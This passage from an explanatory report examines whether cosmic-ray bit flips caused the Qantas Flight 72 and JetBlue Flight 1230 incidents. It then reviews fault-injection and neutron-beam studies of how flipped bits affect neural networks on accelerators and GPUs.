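Airbus did not spot this sequence when it designed the filter in the early 1990s. The filter caused no other such drop in 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. Airbus later replaced it with one that has no 1.2-second hold and rejects a unit whose readings oscillate. The new filter protects against spikes whatever their origin.

### Did a particle cause the spikes?

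The ATSB could not say what started the spikes. It knew of only three cases in 128 million hours of operation by this type of unit. One was Flight 72, another involved the same unit on the same aircraft in September 2006, and the third involved a different unit on another Qantas A330 in December 2008. Each time, the unit malfunctioned until someone switched it off, then worked normally when it was powered up again, which makes the fault a firm error in the IEC's terms. If a particle was involved, it probably put the processor into a bad state that produced repeated spikes.

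The investigators judged software bugs, corrupted software, broken hardware, temperature and vibration to be very unlikely triggers. They judged electromagnetic interference unlikely, including interference from a naval transmitter near Learmonth that had attracted much public interest. For a particle strike, they found "insufficient evidence to estimate likelihood".

A strike was a serious possibility because the processor module had no error-correcting code, and tests in the 1990s had shown that similar memory chips were susceptible to upsets. The ATSB estimated that such memory would have one upset in about 75,000 operating hours at a typical cruising flux. Over 128 million hours, that would be around 1,700 upsets across all units, so a very rare kind of upset could plausibly have occurred three times. The comparison is rough because most units built after 2002 had error correction and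 units also spend time on the ground.

The evidence against radiation as the cause of the spikes is not strong either. In 2005 the manufacturer had tested a unit with the same type of processor module in a neutron beam. The beam corrupted the unit's software within about a minute but produced no spikes. However, this was a single run, and its 14 MeV neutrons were at the low end of the energies that matter in flight.

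A bigger difficulty is that two of the three events happened to the same unit. More than 8,000 units were in service, so if strikes hit them at random, the chance of at least two of the three hitting the same unit would be about 1 in 2,700. The ATSB concluded that the affected units probably had a marginal hardware weakness. But sensitivity to particles can vary tenfold between batches of the same chip, so the weakness could have been an unusually high sensitivity, and a particle strike remains a possible cause.

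An expert told the ATSB that the best way to find out was to expose the affected units to a neutron beam with a broad range of energies. Airbus and the units' manufacturer did not think this worthwhile, and the test never took place. They argued that earlier tests had shown some susceptibility, that newer units had error correction, and that common failures such as shutdowns might prevent a rare one from appearing in the time available.

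Later accounts are more definite than the ATSB was. Dyer and colleagues list a particle as "probably implicated" in the accident. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article from a Belgian space weather centre, wrongly states that the ATSB deemed an upset extremely unlikely. The ATSB used those words about two particles striking the same transistor in one unit. It added that several transistors might produce the same failure, and it did not consider the chance of two such strikes negligible.

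### JetBlue Flight 1230

On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched nose-down at 35,000 feet over the Gulf of Mexico, in smooth air and clear weather. It lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa and landed without further trouble. This account is from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), as republished by the independent website NTSB Reports (2025). Earlier counts were lower, with the NTSB first reporting ten injuries and AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* reporting that 15 people went to hospital.

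JetBlue suspected one of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control the surfaces that make it pitch and roll. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes the defect report that JetBlue sent to the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The report lists a pitch fault in ELAC 2, and flight recorder data also pointed JetBlue's technical staff to that computer. The airline replaced it, and the system then passed its tests.

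The autopilot stayed on during the event. According to preliminary information in a notice from the French investigation bureau, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the autopilot corrected the aircraft's path after four or five seconds, and the pitch-down probably happened while control was switching between ELACs. This conflicts with the account in Visual Approach (2025), a consultancy's newsletter, in which the pilots took manual control after the aircraft began to descend.

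On 28 November, Airbus told operators that it had found a vulnerability in ELAC B computers running software version L104. It warned that, in the worst case, the elevators might move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. This risk is why a 100-foot loss of altitude led to the recall of about 6,000 aircraft.

The European regulator, EASA, and the FAA issued emergency directives the same day. EASA's directive required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, though an aircraft could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where the work could be done. The fix was to return to the earlier software, L103+. By 1 December, according to SIDC, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

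### Was radiation responsible?

The NTSB has said little about the cause. In its text of January 2026, it mentions a preliminary assessment by Airbus that identified the design of the ELAC software as "a possible contributing factor", but it does not mention radiation. The investigation was still open in May 2026, according to *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026), and the NTSB appears to have published no finding since.

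In its press release announcing the recall, Airbus blamed "intense solar radiation" that might corrupt data needed by the flight controls, and its notice to operators referred to solar flares. According to SIDC, Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out every scenario except an upset caused by radiation.

The solar part of this explanation does not match the conditions on the day of the flight. Visual Approach checked satellite measurements for 30 October and the preceding week and found that proton levels were, if anything, slightly lower than usual. SIDC found that no solar proton event was in progress. The flight was also far from the polar regions, where solar particles reach the atmosphere most easily. Airbus wrote only that radiation "may" corrupt the data, so it may have been describing the worst conditions the software could face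 rather than the conditions that day.

An upset can still happen when the Sun is quiet, and SIDC considers an ordinary cosmic ray the most plausible trigger. Dyer and colleagues also call a cosmic ray the probable cause, although they offer no argument specific to this flight. The size of the fleet makes the idea easier to accept. If 6,000 aircraft each fly eight hours a day, a failure that happens once in a million flight hours will occur about every three weeks across the fleet, even without a storm.

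Some press accounts wrongly blamed the incident on the November 2025 storm, which came after the flight. The mistake is understandable because Airbus announced the recall and mentioned solar radiation less than three weeks after the storm. Visual Approach also found articles that blamed a sunspot from October 2023. Airlines had not yet replaced L104 when the storm arrived, and no similar pitch-down is known to have occurred during it. This is only weak evidence that the software could handle solar radiation, because the storm was brief and mainly affected high latitudes.

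Daniels, an engineer who worked on the landing gear software of the Airbus A380, offers a guess about how new software could make a computer more vulnerable to particles. He suspects that L104 added a function whose results the computer's other channels did not cross-check, and that it did not keep triple copies of critical data. Airbus has not published the details that would confirm or refute this.

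The general idea is sound because software can greatly affect what a flipped bit does, even though it doesn't affect how often particles flip bits. Returning to L103+ makes sense if a particle was responsible, but it would make equal sense if L104 had an ordinary bug and no particle was involved. The evidence published so far cannot rule out an ordinary bug.

### Why it is hard to blame a particle

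An upset leaves no damage, which is why many reports end in "no fault found". Investigators depend on what the computer recorded at the time. On Flight 72, the faulty unit's records were of little use because the malfunction had also stopped it from storing fault messages.

Between 2003 and 2008, Qantas had 116 events with fault messages from this type of unit, not counting the spikes. It removed the unit for examination in 24 of them, and the manufacturer attributed two to an upset. A large share of the 116 were temporary faults that shut the unit down. The ATSB had too little information to determine the cause of most of these, so two is a poor estimate of how many events were upsets.

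In one of those two cases, in July 2008, the unit compared the program in its working memory with the permanent copy and found a difference. Five months later, the same unit produced the last of the three known episodes of spikes.

The first episode, in September 2006, also attracted little attention. The crew switched the unit off, and maintenance staff realigned it, ran a system test and found no further fault. The same unit was aboard Flight 72 two years later. The ATSB thought the response was reasonable, because the failure of one unit out of three normally has no effect on a flight. But it criticised airlines' record-keeping, because their databases generally identify the aircraft and the type of equipment but not the individual unit. This makes it easy to miss a fault that follows a unit from one aircraft to another.

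Statistics can sometimes link faults to particles, as they did for the autopilot whose faults varied with altitude and latitude. But this requires many faults, and the ATSB had only three episodes. Error-correcting memory records upsets directly, though mostly those it corrected before they could do harm.

Beam tests can show whether a unit can fail in a particular way, and Dyer and colleagues want neutron tests for equipment that comes back with no fault found. That would be a clear improvement on returning the equipment to service with the failure unexplained. But a beam test can't show that a particle struck the unit on a particular day, and a result from one unit may not apply to another with the same part number.

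Investigators then have to work by elimination, which is how Airbus arrived at radiation as the explanation for Flight 1230. This method can mislead if the list of possible causes is incomplete. The ATSB also ruled out nearly every other cause on its list, but after a three-year investigation it still declined to conclude that a particle was responsible, whereas Airbus reached its explanation in a month. Airbus had good reason to act before it was certain, given what it thought the elevators might do, but evidence that justifies a recall does not necessarily establish the cause.

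Dyer and colleagues suspect that there have been more such events. They point to perhaps three similar cases since 2004 in a voluntary reporting system run by NASA, and ask whether there have been many others. They could be right, since crews and airlines can't reliably recognise an upset. For the same reason, some faults that people blame on cosmic rays may have had other causes.

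## What does a flipped bit do inside a neural network?

After an incident in flight, investigators rarely know which bit flipped, or whether one flipped at all. Researchers who study neural networks avoid this problem by flipping bits deliberately and comparing the network's answers with and without the fault. Working mostly with networks that classify images, they have found that most flips don't change the answer but a few can make it wrong, and that the outcome depends heavily on how the computer represents numbers.

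### One flip in different number formats

A 32-bit floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. One bit stores the sign, eight store the exponent, and 23 store the mantissa, which is multiplied by two raised to the exponent. The format adds 127 to every exponent before storing it, so 0.5, which is 1.0 × 2⁻¹, has a stored exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary. If the first of those bits flips, the stored exponent becomes 254, and the number becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

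A 16-bit floating-point number has only five exponent bits, so the same flip turns 0.5 into 32,768. Flips elsewhere in the number do far less:

| Bit that flips in 0.5 | Result in 32-bit floating point | Result in 16-bit floating point |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 32,768 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.002 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 | 1 |
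| Highest mantissa bit | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.50000006 | 0.5005 |

The highest exponent bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2 in magnitude, which includes nearly all trained weights. Flipping it multiplies a 32-bit weight below 1 in magnitude by 2¹²⁸, and turns a weight between 1 and 2 in magnitude into infinity or the special value "not a number". The next few exponent bits are 1 in a typical 32-bit weight, so flipping one of them shrinks the weight almost to zero. The bfloat16 format, which many large networks use, has only 16 bits but keeps the eight-bit exponent, so flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸ in both formats.

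Quantised networks store weights as small integers, usually of 8 bits, that represent multiples of a fixed step. A single flip can change an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps. If the step is 1/128, a weight of 0.5 is stored as 64, and the worst flip changes it to −64, which represents −0.5. This is a large error, but the new value is still an ordinary size for a weight.

### How the error spreads or disappears

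A layer multiplies each weight by an activation and adds up the products. Suppose a flipped bit changes a 16-bit weight from 0.5 to 32,768 and the activation is 0.2. The product should be 0.1 but is about 6,554, which outweighs everything else in the sum. If the activation is zero, the product is still zero and the flip has no effect on that sum.

The sum then passes through an activation function, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. A huge negative error therefore becomes zero, and the network can usually do without one activation, but a huge positive error passes through at full size. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) found that, for this reason, flips in positive weights were more dangerous than flips in negative ones. Replacing ReLU with PReLU, which lets negative values through, raised the share of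 weights with at least one dangerous bit from 50% to 99%.

Many image networks also use max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. It discards a wrong value unless that value is the largest, so, like ReLU, it removes many errors but lets large positive ones through. Li, Hari and colleagues simulated faults in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and found that ReLU and pooling masked an average of 84% of them before they reached the last layer (*Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, 2017).

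Some kinds of normalisation shrink large errors. AlexNet's first two layers scale each value according to the values around it, and Li and colleagues found that faults in those layers very rarely changed the answer. Batch normalisation, a more recent method, gives much less protection. When Hong and colleagues added it to one network along with another common training technique, the share of vulnerable weights fell only from 46.8% to 46.0%. This is probably because batch normalisation in a network in service normally uses constants fixed during training, so it does not adjust when a fault produces a very large value.

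An error that survives these steps can spread. A wrong activation affects only nearby outputs in a convolutional layer, but all outputs in a fully connected layer. Faults in AlexNet's last three layers, which are fully connected, were more likely to change the answer, partly because they act almost directly on the final scores.

The network then picks the class with the highest score, so wrong scores are harmless if the same class still scores highest. In *ESupNNet*, Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026) flipped one random bit in a random parameter of a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99% accuracy, and the network then read a 5 as a 7. The other scores still looked like those for a 5. For example, a real 7 normally gets its lowest score for 6, but here the score for 6 was among the highest.

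The size of the error in a value is a good predictor of whether the network's answer will change. *FIdelity* (He, Balaprakash and Li, 2020) examined faults that corrupted a single output of one layer in three 16-bit floating-point networks. The final answer changed in under 4% of cases when that output was off by 100 or less, and in over 45% when it was off by more.

### Weights, activations and control logic

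A flipped weight stays wrong until the system reloads it, so a network that processes 30 camera frames a second would use it on 108,000 frames in an hour. A flipped activation would normally affect only one of those frames. Software that compares several frames before acting may therefore tolerate a flipped activation, but it is much less likely to tolerate a flipped weight.

Errors in weights also tend to do more damage within a single inference than errors in activations. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so one wrong weight can affect a whole output channel, while one wrong activation affects a much smaller area. Reagen, Gupta and colleagues (2018) found in *Ares* that the activations of two large image classifiers tolerated up to 50 times the error rate that their weights did.

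Hardware can make this worse by reusing data. Accelerators, chips built for neural-network arithmetic, copy weights into small buffers to avoid fetching them repeatedly from main memory. Li and colleagues simulated the Eyeriss accelerator and found that a flip changed AlexNet's answer 3.17% of the time when it occurred in a buffer holding weights, compared with 0.16% in the larger buffer that holds data shared across the chip.

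An accelerator also has flip-flops that control the calculation instead of holding its numbers. Some control a single result, such as one that marks a product as ready for the next step. Others, called global control flip-flops, store settings for a whole layer, including its size, its number format and where its data begin in memory. A study by He and colleagues estimated that these made up 11.3% of the flip-flops in NVDLA, an open-source accelerator from Nvidia. A flip in one of them can corrupt most of a layer at once, and when about 10% of a layer's outputs are wrong, the final answer is right only about 15% of the time. The study therefore counted every fault in an active global control flip-flop as a failure. Its circuit simulations supported this, because only about 9.5% of such faults were masked.

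On an FPGA, a flipped configuration bit can make the network repeat the same mistake on every inference, even if all the stored weights are correct.

### How fault injection works

Researchers can flip bits at several levels, and the choice affects which faults they can study.

| Level | Where the bit flips | What it can reach | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | In an array of weights or activations | The network's stored values | Control logic and values that exist only inside the chip |
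| Instruction | In the result of one machine instruction on a real processor | Registers, including memory addresses and loop counters, so it can cause crashes | Scheduling and other logic that instructions do not expose |
| Circuit | In a chosen flip-flop of a simulated chip, at a chosen clock cycle | Both arithmetic and control logic | Parts of the system outside the simulated design |

Software injection is fast because the network can still run on an ordinary graphics processor. *Ares* works this way and slows the network by a factor of less than 3.5. Reagen and colleagues checked it against a real accelerator whose memory they made unreliable by lowering the voltage, and the classification errors agreed to within 12% on average. This is good evidence that software injection can reproduce faults in stored weights, but the test covered only one small network and no other kind of fault.

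Instruction-level tools come closer to what the processor does. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) applies them to language models. Reagen and colleagues cite slowdowns of up to 488 times for those that modify a program's instructions as it runs.

Circuit simulation gives the most detail and takes the longest. He and colleagues estimated that a full study of their networks by simulation would take more than 100 million processor-hours. They instead worked out from the accelerator's design which outputs each circuit fault would corrupt, then corrupted those outputs in software. They checked this software method against 60,000 circuit-level injections. For faults in the arithmetic, it gave exactly the same wrong values as the simulation in all 8,262 cases where the fault had an effect.

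In the same study, the simpler method of flipping one bit in one software value underestimated the accelerator's failure rate by a factor of up to 25. Many studies use this method, and the error is a serious problem at least for those that try to predict the failure rate of a whole chip. The method is much easier to defend for faults in weight memory, the largest target in many systems. Beam tests expose the whole chip to radiation, including parts none of these methods reach, but they reveal little about where a fault began.

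Even with a fast tool, testing every bit of a large network takes too long. Hong and colleagues calculated that a complete test of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, would take 942 days on their computers. Researchers therefore test a random sample of faults. *TreeFI* (2026) argues that existing sampling methods overlook how much a flip's effect depends on the value it corrupts. For example, a flip in the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into an enormous number but turns 3 into a tiny one. The paper's method groups values that a flip affects in similar ways and uses the groups to guide sampling.

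Studies also differ in how many bits they flip. Li and colleagues flip one per run. In *RAPID-DNN*, Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026) give every weight or activation the same chance of corruption, so a single run may contain many faults. Their method suits a chip running at a very low voltage, where errors may be common. At cruising altitude in quiet conditions, the 25-megabyte network in the earlier example would have about one upset every 17 hours, so a single flip is more realistic if the system reloads its weights regularly.

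### Three early studies

In 2017 Li and colleagues published one of the first large studies of soft errors in modern neural networks. They tested four image classifiers in six number formats on a simulated accelerator, injecting 3,000 faults into each latch, one fault per run. They counted a failure whenever the fault changed the network's top class.

The number format made a large difference. In AlexNet, 0.38% of faults changed the top class with 32-bit floating-point numbers. Fixed-point formats reserve a set number of bits for the whole-number part and the rest for the fraction. In a 32-bit fixed-point format with 21 integer bits, the failure rate was 7.19%. In another of the same length with only five integer bits, it was 240 times lower. Values in the network cluster around zero, so the extra integer bits are of little use, but flipping one can produce a huge number.

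The smallest of the four networks, ConvNet, was by far the most fragile. About 70% of flips in the accelerator's main buffer changed its answer, compared with 0.16% for AlexNet. Li and colleagues attribute this to ConvNet having fewer layers to mask errors. The number format probably contributed too. It could hold values up to about 32, while normal values in ConvNet's first three layers stayed within about 2.2 of zero. A flip could therefore create an unusually large value in those layers, but not in AlexNet's early layers, where values were normally in the hundreds.

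A year later, Reagen and colleagues corrupted the weights of five image networks and one speech network at increasing rates to measure how many wrong bits each could tolerate before its accuracy fell. When all six used the same 16-bit fixed-point format, the highest error rate with no loss of accuracy ranged from 4 × 10⁻⁹ per bit for VGG16 to 6 × 10⁻⁶ for a small digit classifier. For VGG16, that is about nine flips in 2.2 billion bits. Above these rates, accuracy declined slowly at first, then collapsed when the error rate was much higher.

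Some layers could tolerate an error rate as much as 2,781 times higher than other layers of the same network. The average for a whole network is therefore a poor guide to which layers need protection. Averaging over many tests can also be misleading. At one high error rate, the digit classifier misclassified 12.2% of images on average, but the median was only 6.8%, because a few patterns of flips did much more damage than the rest.

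Hong and colleagues tested 19 image classifiers with 32-bit floating-point weights. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping one of its bits cut the network's accuracy by more than a tenth. In eight small networks, they flipped every bit of every weight. In the largest, they sampled 20,000 weights at a time and flipped only the highest exponent bit of each.

In nearly every network, between 40% and 50% of the weights were vulnerable. All 19 networks had at least one weight in which a single flipped bit could eliminate more than 90% of the network's accuracy. The damaging flips always turned a 0 into a 1, including all 1,185,964 of them in a version of AlexNet trained on small photographs.

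Those figures can make radiation seem more dangerous than it is, because usually only one of a vulnerable weight's 32 bits is dangerous. Hong and colleagues estimate that a random flip in VGG16 has at least a 1.3% chance of causing this much damage. They were mainly interested in deliberate attacks, in which someone chooses the most harmful bit, whereas a particle hits bits at random.

### Do smaller number formats help?

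Quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision, greatly reduces the damage from bit flips in those weights. Hong and colleagues found that it cut the share of vulnerable weights in small digit classifiers from about 50% to 1–2%. Classifying digits is an easy task, however, and a network with less margin for error may benefit less.

The evidence for the rest of the accelerator is less clear. Yi He and colleagues ran 46 million fault injections in software on five kinds of network, and compared number formats on three of them. The 16-bit floating-point versions usually failed most often, but 8-bit integer versions generally failed more often than 16-bit integer ones. The team suggests that when both integer formats cover a similar range, an error of the same size is more likely to change an 8-bit network's answer because its precision is lower.

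A review of later work by Li, Hari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, lists failure rates of 0.15% to 0.8% for faults in the activations of six 8-bit image classifiers. The two 16-bit floating-point networks from the 2017 study had rates of about 0.3%. Because the studies injected faults in different places, this comparison does not show that 8-bit activations are worse, nor does it suggest that they are much safer.

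One reason is that an 8-bit network does some of its arithmetic in more than 8 bits. In *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025) simulated the circuit of a systolic array, a grid of multipliers through which data move in step. The inputs and weights had 8 bits, but the running totals had 32, because adding up many products produces larger numbers. The accelerator then scaled down each final total and clipped it to fit into 8 bits.

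The researchers flipped random flip-flops at random clock cycles and compared each result with a fault-free run. Flips in the 8-bit registers rarely changed the classification. The most vulnerable register was the 32-bit accumulator, which holds a total while the array adds to it:

| Network | Task | Accuracy without faults | Highest misclassification rate after a flip in the accumulator |
|---|---|---|---|
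| Three fully connected layers | Handwritten digits | 96.9% | About 25% |
| LeNet, a small convolutional network | Handwritten digits | 98.6% | About 2.5% |
| LeNet | Small photographs in ten classes | 70.8% | About 30% |

The accumulator is vulnerable because its top bits represent large numbers and it holds each total for many clock cycles. Clipping limits the damage by keeping the layer's output a valid 8-bit number whatever happens to the 32-bit total, but up to 30% of these flips still changed the answer. However, an accelerator has only one such accumulator per column of the array, so particles will hit accumulators much less often than they hit the weight memory.

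Jonckers and colleagues think LeNet did better than the first network because it has more redundancy, and that it did worse on photographs because it had not learned that task as well, leaving it less margin for error. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm them because it included only three combinations of network and task, and accuracy changed along with the task. A better test would train the same network to several levels of accuracy on a single task.

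In most of these results, a failure means a change in the top class. This measure does not suit semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel, for example to separate runway from grass. A flip may mislabel one patch and leave the rest correct, and whether that is a failure depends on what the patch contains. He et al. had a similar problem with object detection and translation. They counted an output as correct if its quality score stayed within 10% or 20% of the normal score, and the choice of limit greatly affected the estimated failure rate.

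### Are neural networks naturally fault-tolerant?

*Achilles Bits in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, 2020) traces the belief that neural networks tolerate changes to their parameters to 1990, when Yann LeCun showed that a network could lose 60% of its parameters without performing worse. Engineers have since made networks smaller by removing up to 90% of their parameters.

LeCun's pruning result is weak evidence about bit flips. Pruning sets a weight to zero, so the weight changes by only its own size, and engineers choose weights that the network can do without. A flip in the highest exponent bit can make a weight 10³⁸ times larger. LeCun's result does suggest that a network will usually still work after a flip that shrinks one weight to nearly zero, and the tests of 1-to-0 flips support this.

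Hong and colleagues cite work by Qin and others in which an image classifier lost no more than 5% of its accuracy when random errors corrupted 2,600 of its 2.5 million parameters. The AlexNet that Hong's team tested was the same size, and about 1.5% of all possible flips in its 32-bit weights were damaging. At that rate, 2,600 random flips would include nearly 40 damaging ones. The two results are hard to reconcile unless Qin's team used a narrower number format or a milder kind of error.

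Neural networks tolerate flips in most bits, but not in a few. In nearly all the networks listed in the review by Li and colleagues, between about 0.1% and 1.6% of faults changed the output. Li and colleagues call such networks "naturally highly resilient", but also warn that a single fault can cause a safety violation. Both statements are right, and whether the tolerance is good enough depends on how many upsets occur and what the system does with a wrong answer.

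A neural network's tolerance of flipped bits may not be good enough for cars. Yi He and colleagues estimated that unprotected flip-flops in an accelerator running Yolo, an object-detection network, would cause 9.5 failures per billion hours. Those flip-flops' share of the limit in the strictest automotive standard would be about 0.2 failures per billion hours. An aircraft at cruising altitude also encounters several hundred times as many neutrons as a car at sea level.

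The same reasoning gives a rough rate for damaging weight errors in flight. At 0.06 upsets per hour, if the 25-megabyte network's weights were 32-bit floating-point numbers and 1.3% of flips were damaging, it would lose more than a tenth of its accuracy about once every 1,300 flight hours. If the weights were 8-bit integers and 1% to 2% of them had one dangerous bit each, this would happen about once every 7,000 to 13,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would have about eight such events a day with floating-point weights and about one with integer weights.

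These estimates apply results from a few image classifiers to an untested network, and the 8-bit figure relies on handwritten digits. They also leave out flips that reduce accuracy by less than a tenth. Such a flip could still make the network misread one kind of image every time, and a check of overall accuracy might not reveal this.

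## What do particle-beam tests show that simulated bit flips miss?

Researchers who inject faults in software have to decide in advance what a fault looks like, and most have assumed a single flipped bit. Beam tests don't need this assumption, because researchers put a working chip in a beam of neutrons and record what goes wrong. In tests on graphics processing units (GPUs), one neutron often corrupted many values at once. Errors like these change a neural network's answer far more often than a single flipped bit does.

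### How a beam test works

Many of these tests take place at ChipIR, at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in England, or at LANSCE in Los Alamos, New Mexico. Both are spallation sources, in which an accelerator fires protons at a heavy-metal target to knock neutrons out of its nuclei. The neutrons have a similar range of energies to those in the atmosphere, but there are far more of them. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) used about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, nearly a billion times the flux at sea level. One minute at that flux delivers as many neutrons as 1,844 years on the ground, or about 35,000 hours at cruising altitude.

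Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025) describe a typical procedure in *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*. They tested a small Google accelerator, a type of tensor processing unit (TPU), attached to a separate host computer.

1. The researchers load the network, a set of test images and the correct output for each image.
2. They aim the beam at the accelerator and keep the host out of it, so that any errors come from the accelerator.
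3. The accelerator processes the images over and over. The host compares each output with the correct one and logs any difference as silent data corruption, even if the top class is still right.
4. If the program crashes or hangs, the researchers count a detected unrecoverable error and restart it.
5. They divide the number of errors by the fluence, the total number of neutrons per square centimetre, to get the cross-section, then multiply that by a natural flux to estimate the error rate in service.

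For example, 100 wrong outputs at a fluence of 10¹¹ neutrons per square centimetre give a cross-section of 10⁻⁹ square centimetres. At 6,000 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, that is one wrong output in about 167,000 flight hours.

This scaling assumes that faults occur one at a time, as they normally do in service. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues kept the rate below one error per 1,000 runs, so two faults would rarely affect the same run.

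The width of the error bars depends mainly on how many errors the researchers count. With 100 errors, the true rate is probably within about 20% of the measured one. With ten, it could be half the measured rate or nearly twice as high. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (Hari, Rech and colleagues, 2020) reports more than 15 hours of beam time on one GPU running seven small programs. The narrowest error bars ran from 27% below the measured rate to 38% above it, and the widest from 69% below to 261% above.

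### Object detectors on GPUs

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues irradiated two Nvidia GPUs, the K40 and the newer V100. The GPUs ran three object detectors (YOLOv1, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN), which locate and label objects in an image, and the image classifier ResNet. The team tested each network in the beam for at least 24 hours. They called a silent error critical if it changed the classification or the detected objects, for example by missing a pedestrian or adding a nonexistent one. They called other silent errors tolerable.

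Crashes and hangs were more common than silent errors in every network. Of the silent errors in YOLOv3, 27% were critical with 32-bit floating-point numbers and 21% with 16-bit ones.

The V100 always had error-correcting code switched on, but the team tested the K40 with and without it. Error correction greatly reduced tolerable errors but not critical ones, so the critical share of errors rose from 8% to 61% in YOLOv1 and from 5% to 25% in Faster R-CNN. Error correction on these GPUs protects memory, including registers and caches, but not the schedulers or arithmetic circuits, where a fault can do more damage.

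The paper also states that error correction cut the networks' total silent errors by 14% to 22%, but the numbers make more sense if total errors fell *to* 14–22% of their previous level. A cut of only 14% to 22% would mean that critical errors in YOLOv1 rose about sixfold, which is hard to believe.

### Why one neutron can corrupt many values

Matrix multiplication accounts for 70% to 86% of the operations in these networks, so the team also irradiated GPUs that were running only matrix multiplication. Most faults corrupted more than one value in the output matrix.

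Each output value combines one row of the first matrix with one column of the second:

cᵢⱼ = aᵢ₁b₁ⱼ + aᵢ₂b₂ⱼ + … + aᵢₙbₙⱼ

A fault in one of these sums gives one wrong output. If an input such as aᵢ₁ is corrupted in a cache, every output in row i that uses it may be wrong, which produces a line of errors.

Faults in shared control circuits can affect a whole block of the output. A GPU divides its work among thousands of threads, which it runs in groups of 32 called warps. The threads in a warp carry out the same instruction together, so one upset in the scheduler that manages them can corrupt 32 results. The GPU also splits a large matrix into rectangular tiles. If an upset sends a thread to the wrong processor or stops some threads from synchronising, most of a tile can be wrong.

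Error-correcting code removes many single and line errors, because these often begin in memory. Block errors therefore make up a larger share of the remaining errors, and they are potentially the most harmful to a neural network.

### The 8.66-fold gap

The team then tried to reproduce this damage with instruction-level fault injection on a real GPU. They injected four kinds of faults into YOLOv3, with 2,000 faults of each kind for each number format.

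| Injected fault | Detections changed, 32-bit | Detections changed, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| One flipped bit in one result | 2.9% | 9.3% |
| Zeros in all 32 threads of a warp | 4.0% | 13.7% |
| A random value in one result | 39.0% | 26.9% |
| Random values in all 32 threads of a warp | 50.1% | 45.7% |

The four kinds together caused 8.66 times as many critical errors as single flips in the 32-bit network, and 3.53 times as many in the 16-bit one. Both ratios compare one set of injected faults with another, although the paper's abstract can be misread as comparing injection with the beam for the 8.66 figure. The critical share was also higher in the beam tests than with single flips. For 32-bit numbers it was 27%, about nine times the 2.9% for single flips. For 16-bit numbers it was 21%, only a little over twice the single-flip figure.

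The reason is probably the highest exponent bit, which is the most damaging one to flip. A single random flip has a 1 in 32 (3.1%) chance of hitting that bit, close to the 2.9% in the table. In a random 32-bit pattern, the same bit is 1 half the time.

The combined faults changed detections about a quarter of the time, close to the beam's critical shares, but two differences between the tests make this match less meaningful. The team ran the injections only on images for which the beam had already caused critical errors, and such images are probably easier to disturb than most. The beam percentages also exclude masked faults, which can't be counted in a beam test, while the injection percentages appear to include them. Neither difference affects the comparison between kinds of fault, because the team tested all four kinds on the same images. Single flips clearly underestimate the damage,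 but by how much is uncertain for other networks and chips.

### Testing one instruction at a time

Hari and colleagues had already found a way to measure which faults a GPU produces. They irradiated a K40 running small programs that each repeated one type of instruction. In the integer-addition program, every sum fed into later sums, so an error anywhere in a chain of about 45 additions would normally change the final value. The program then saved all the intermediate results, so the researchers could see where the error had started.

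This was the first level of their model. For the second, they injected the same error patterns into complete programs to see how often the output changed. To estimate a program's silent error rate, they multiplied three quantities for each instruction type and error pattern:

- the share of the program's instructions that are of that type
- the rate at which the beam produced that pattern in that type of instruction
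- the probability that the pattern changes the program's output

They added up the products and scaled the total by how fast the program issues instructions.

The estimates fell within the error bars of direct beam tests for four programs, none of them a neural network. When the researchers assumed that every wrong instruction result would spoil the output, they overestimated the error rate more than tenfold for six programs. Injecting flips without the beam data gave a different ranking of the most vulnerable programs. With the combined method, engineers need the beam only once for each generation of GPU and can then assess new programs by injection.

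Half of the faults that Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues injected affected a whole warp. The share was about 28% when the beam corrupted the results of fused multiply-add, an instruction used for much of a neural network's arithmetic on a GPU. Every one of those errors had at least two wrong bits. These figures probably rest on only a dozen or so errors, judging by the error bars.

If double flips are no worse than single ones, and warp-wide errors are half zeros and half random values, applying the measured proportions to the table's 32-bit column still gives a total of about a quarter. So the exact share of warp-wide faults may matter less than allowing several bits of a value to be wrong.

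### Vision transformers

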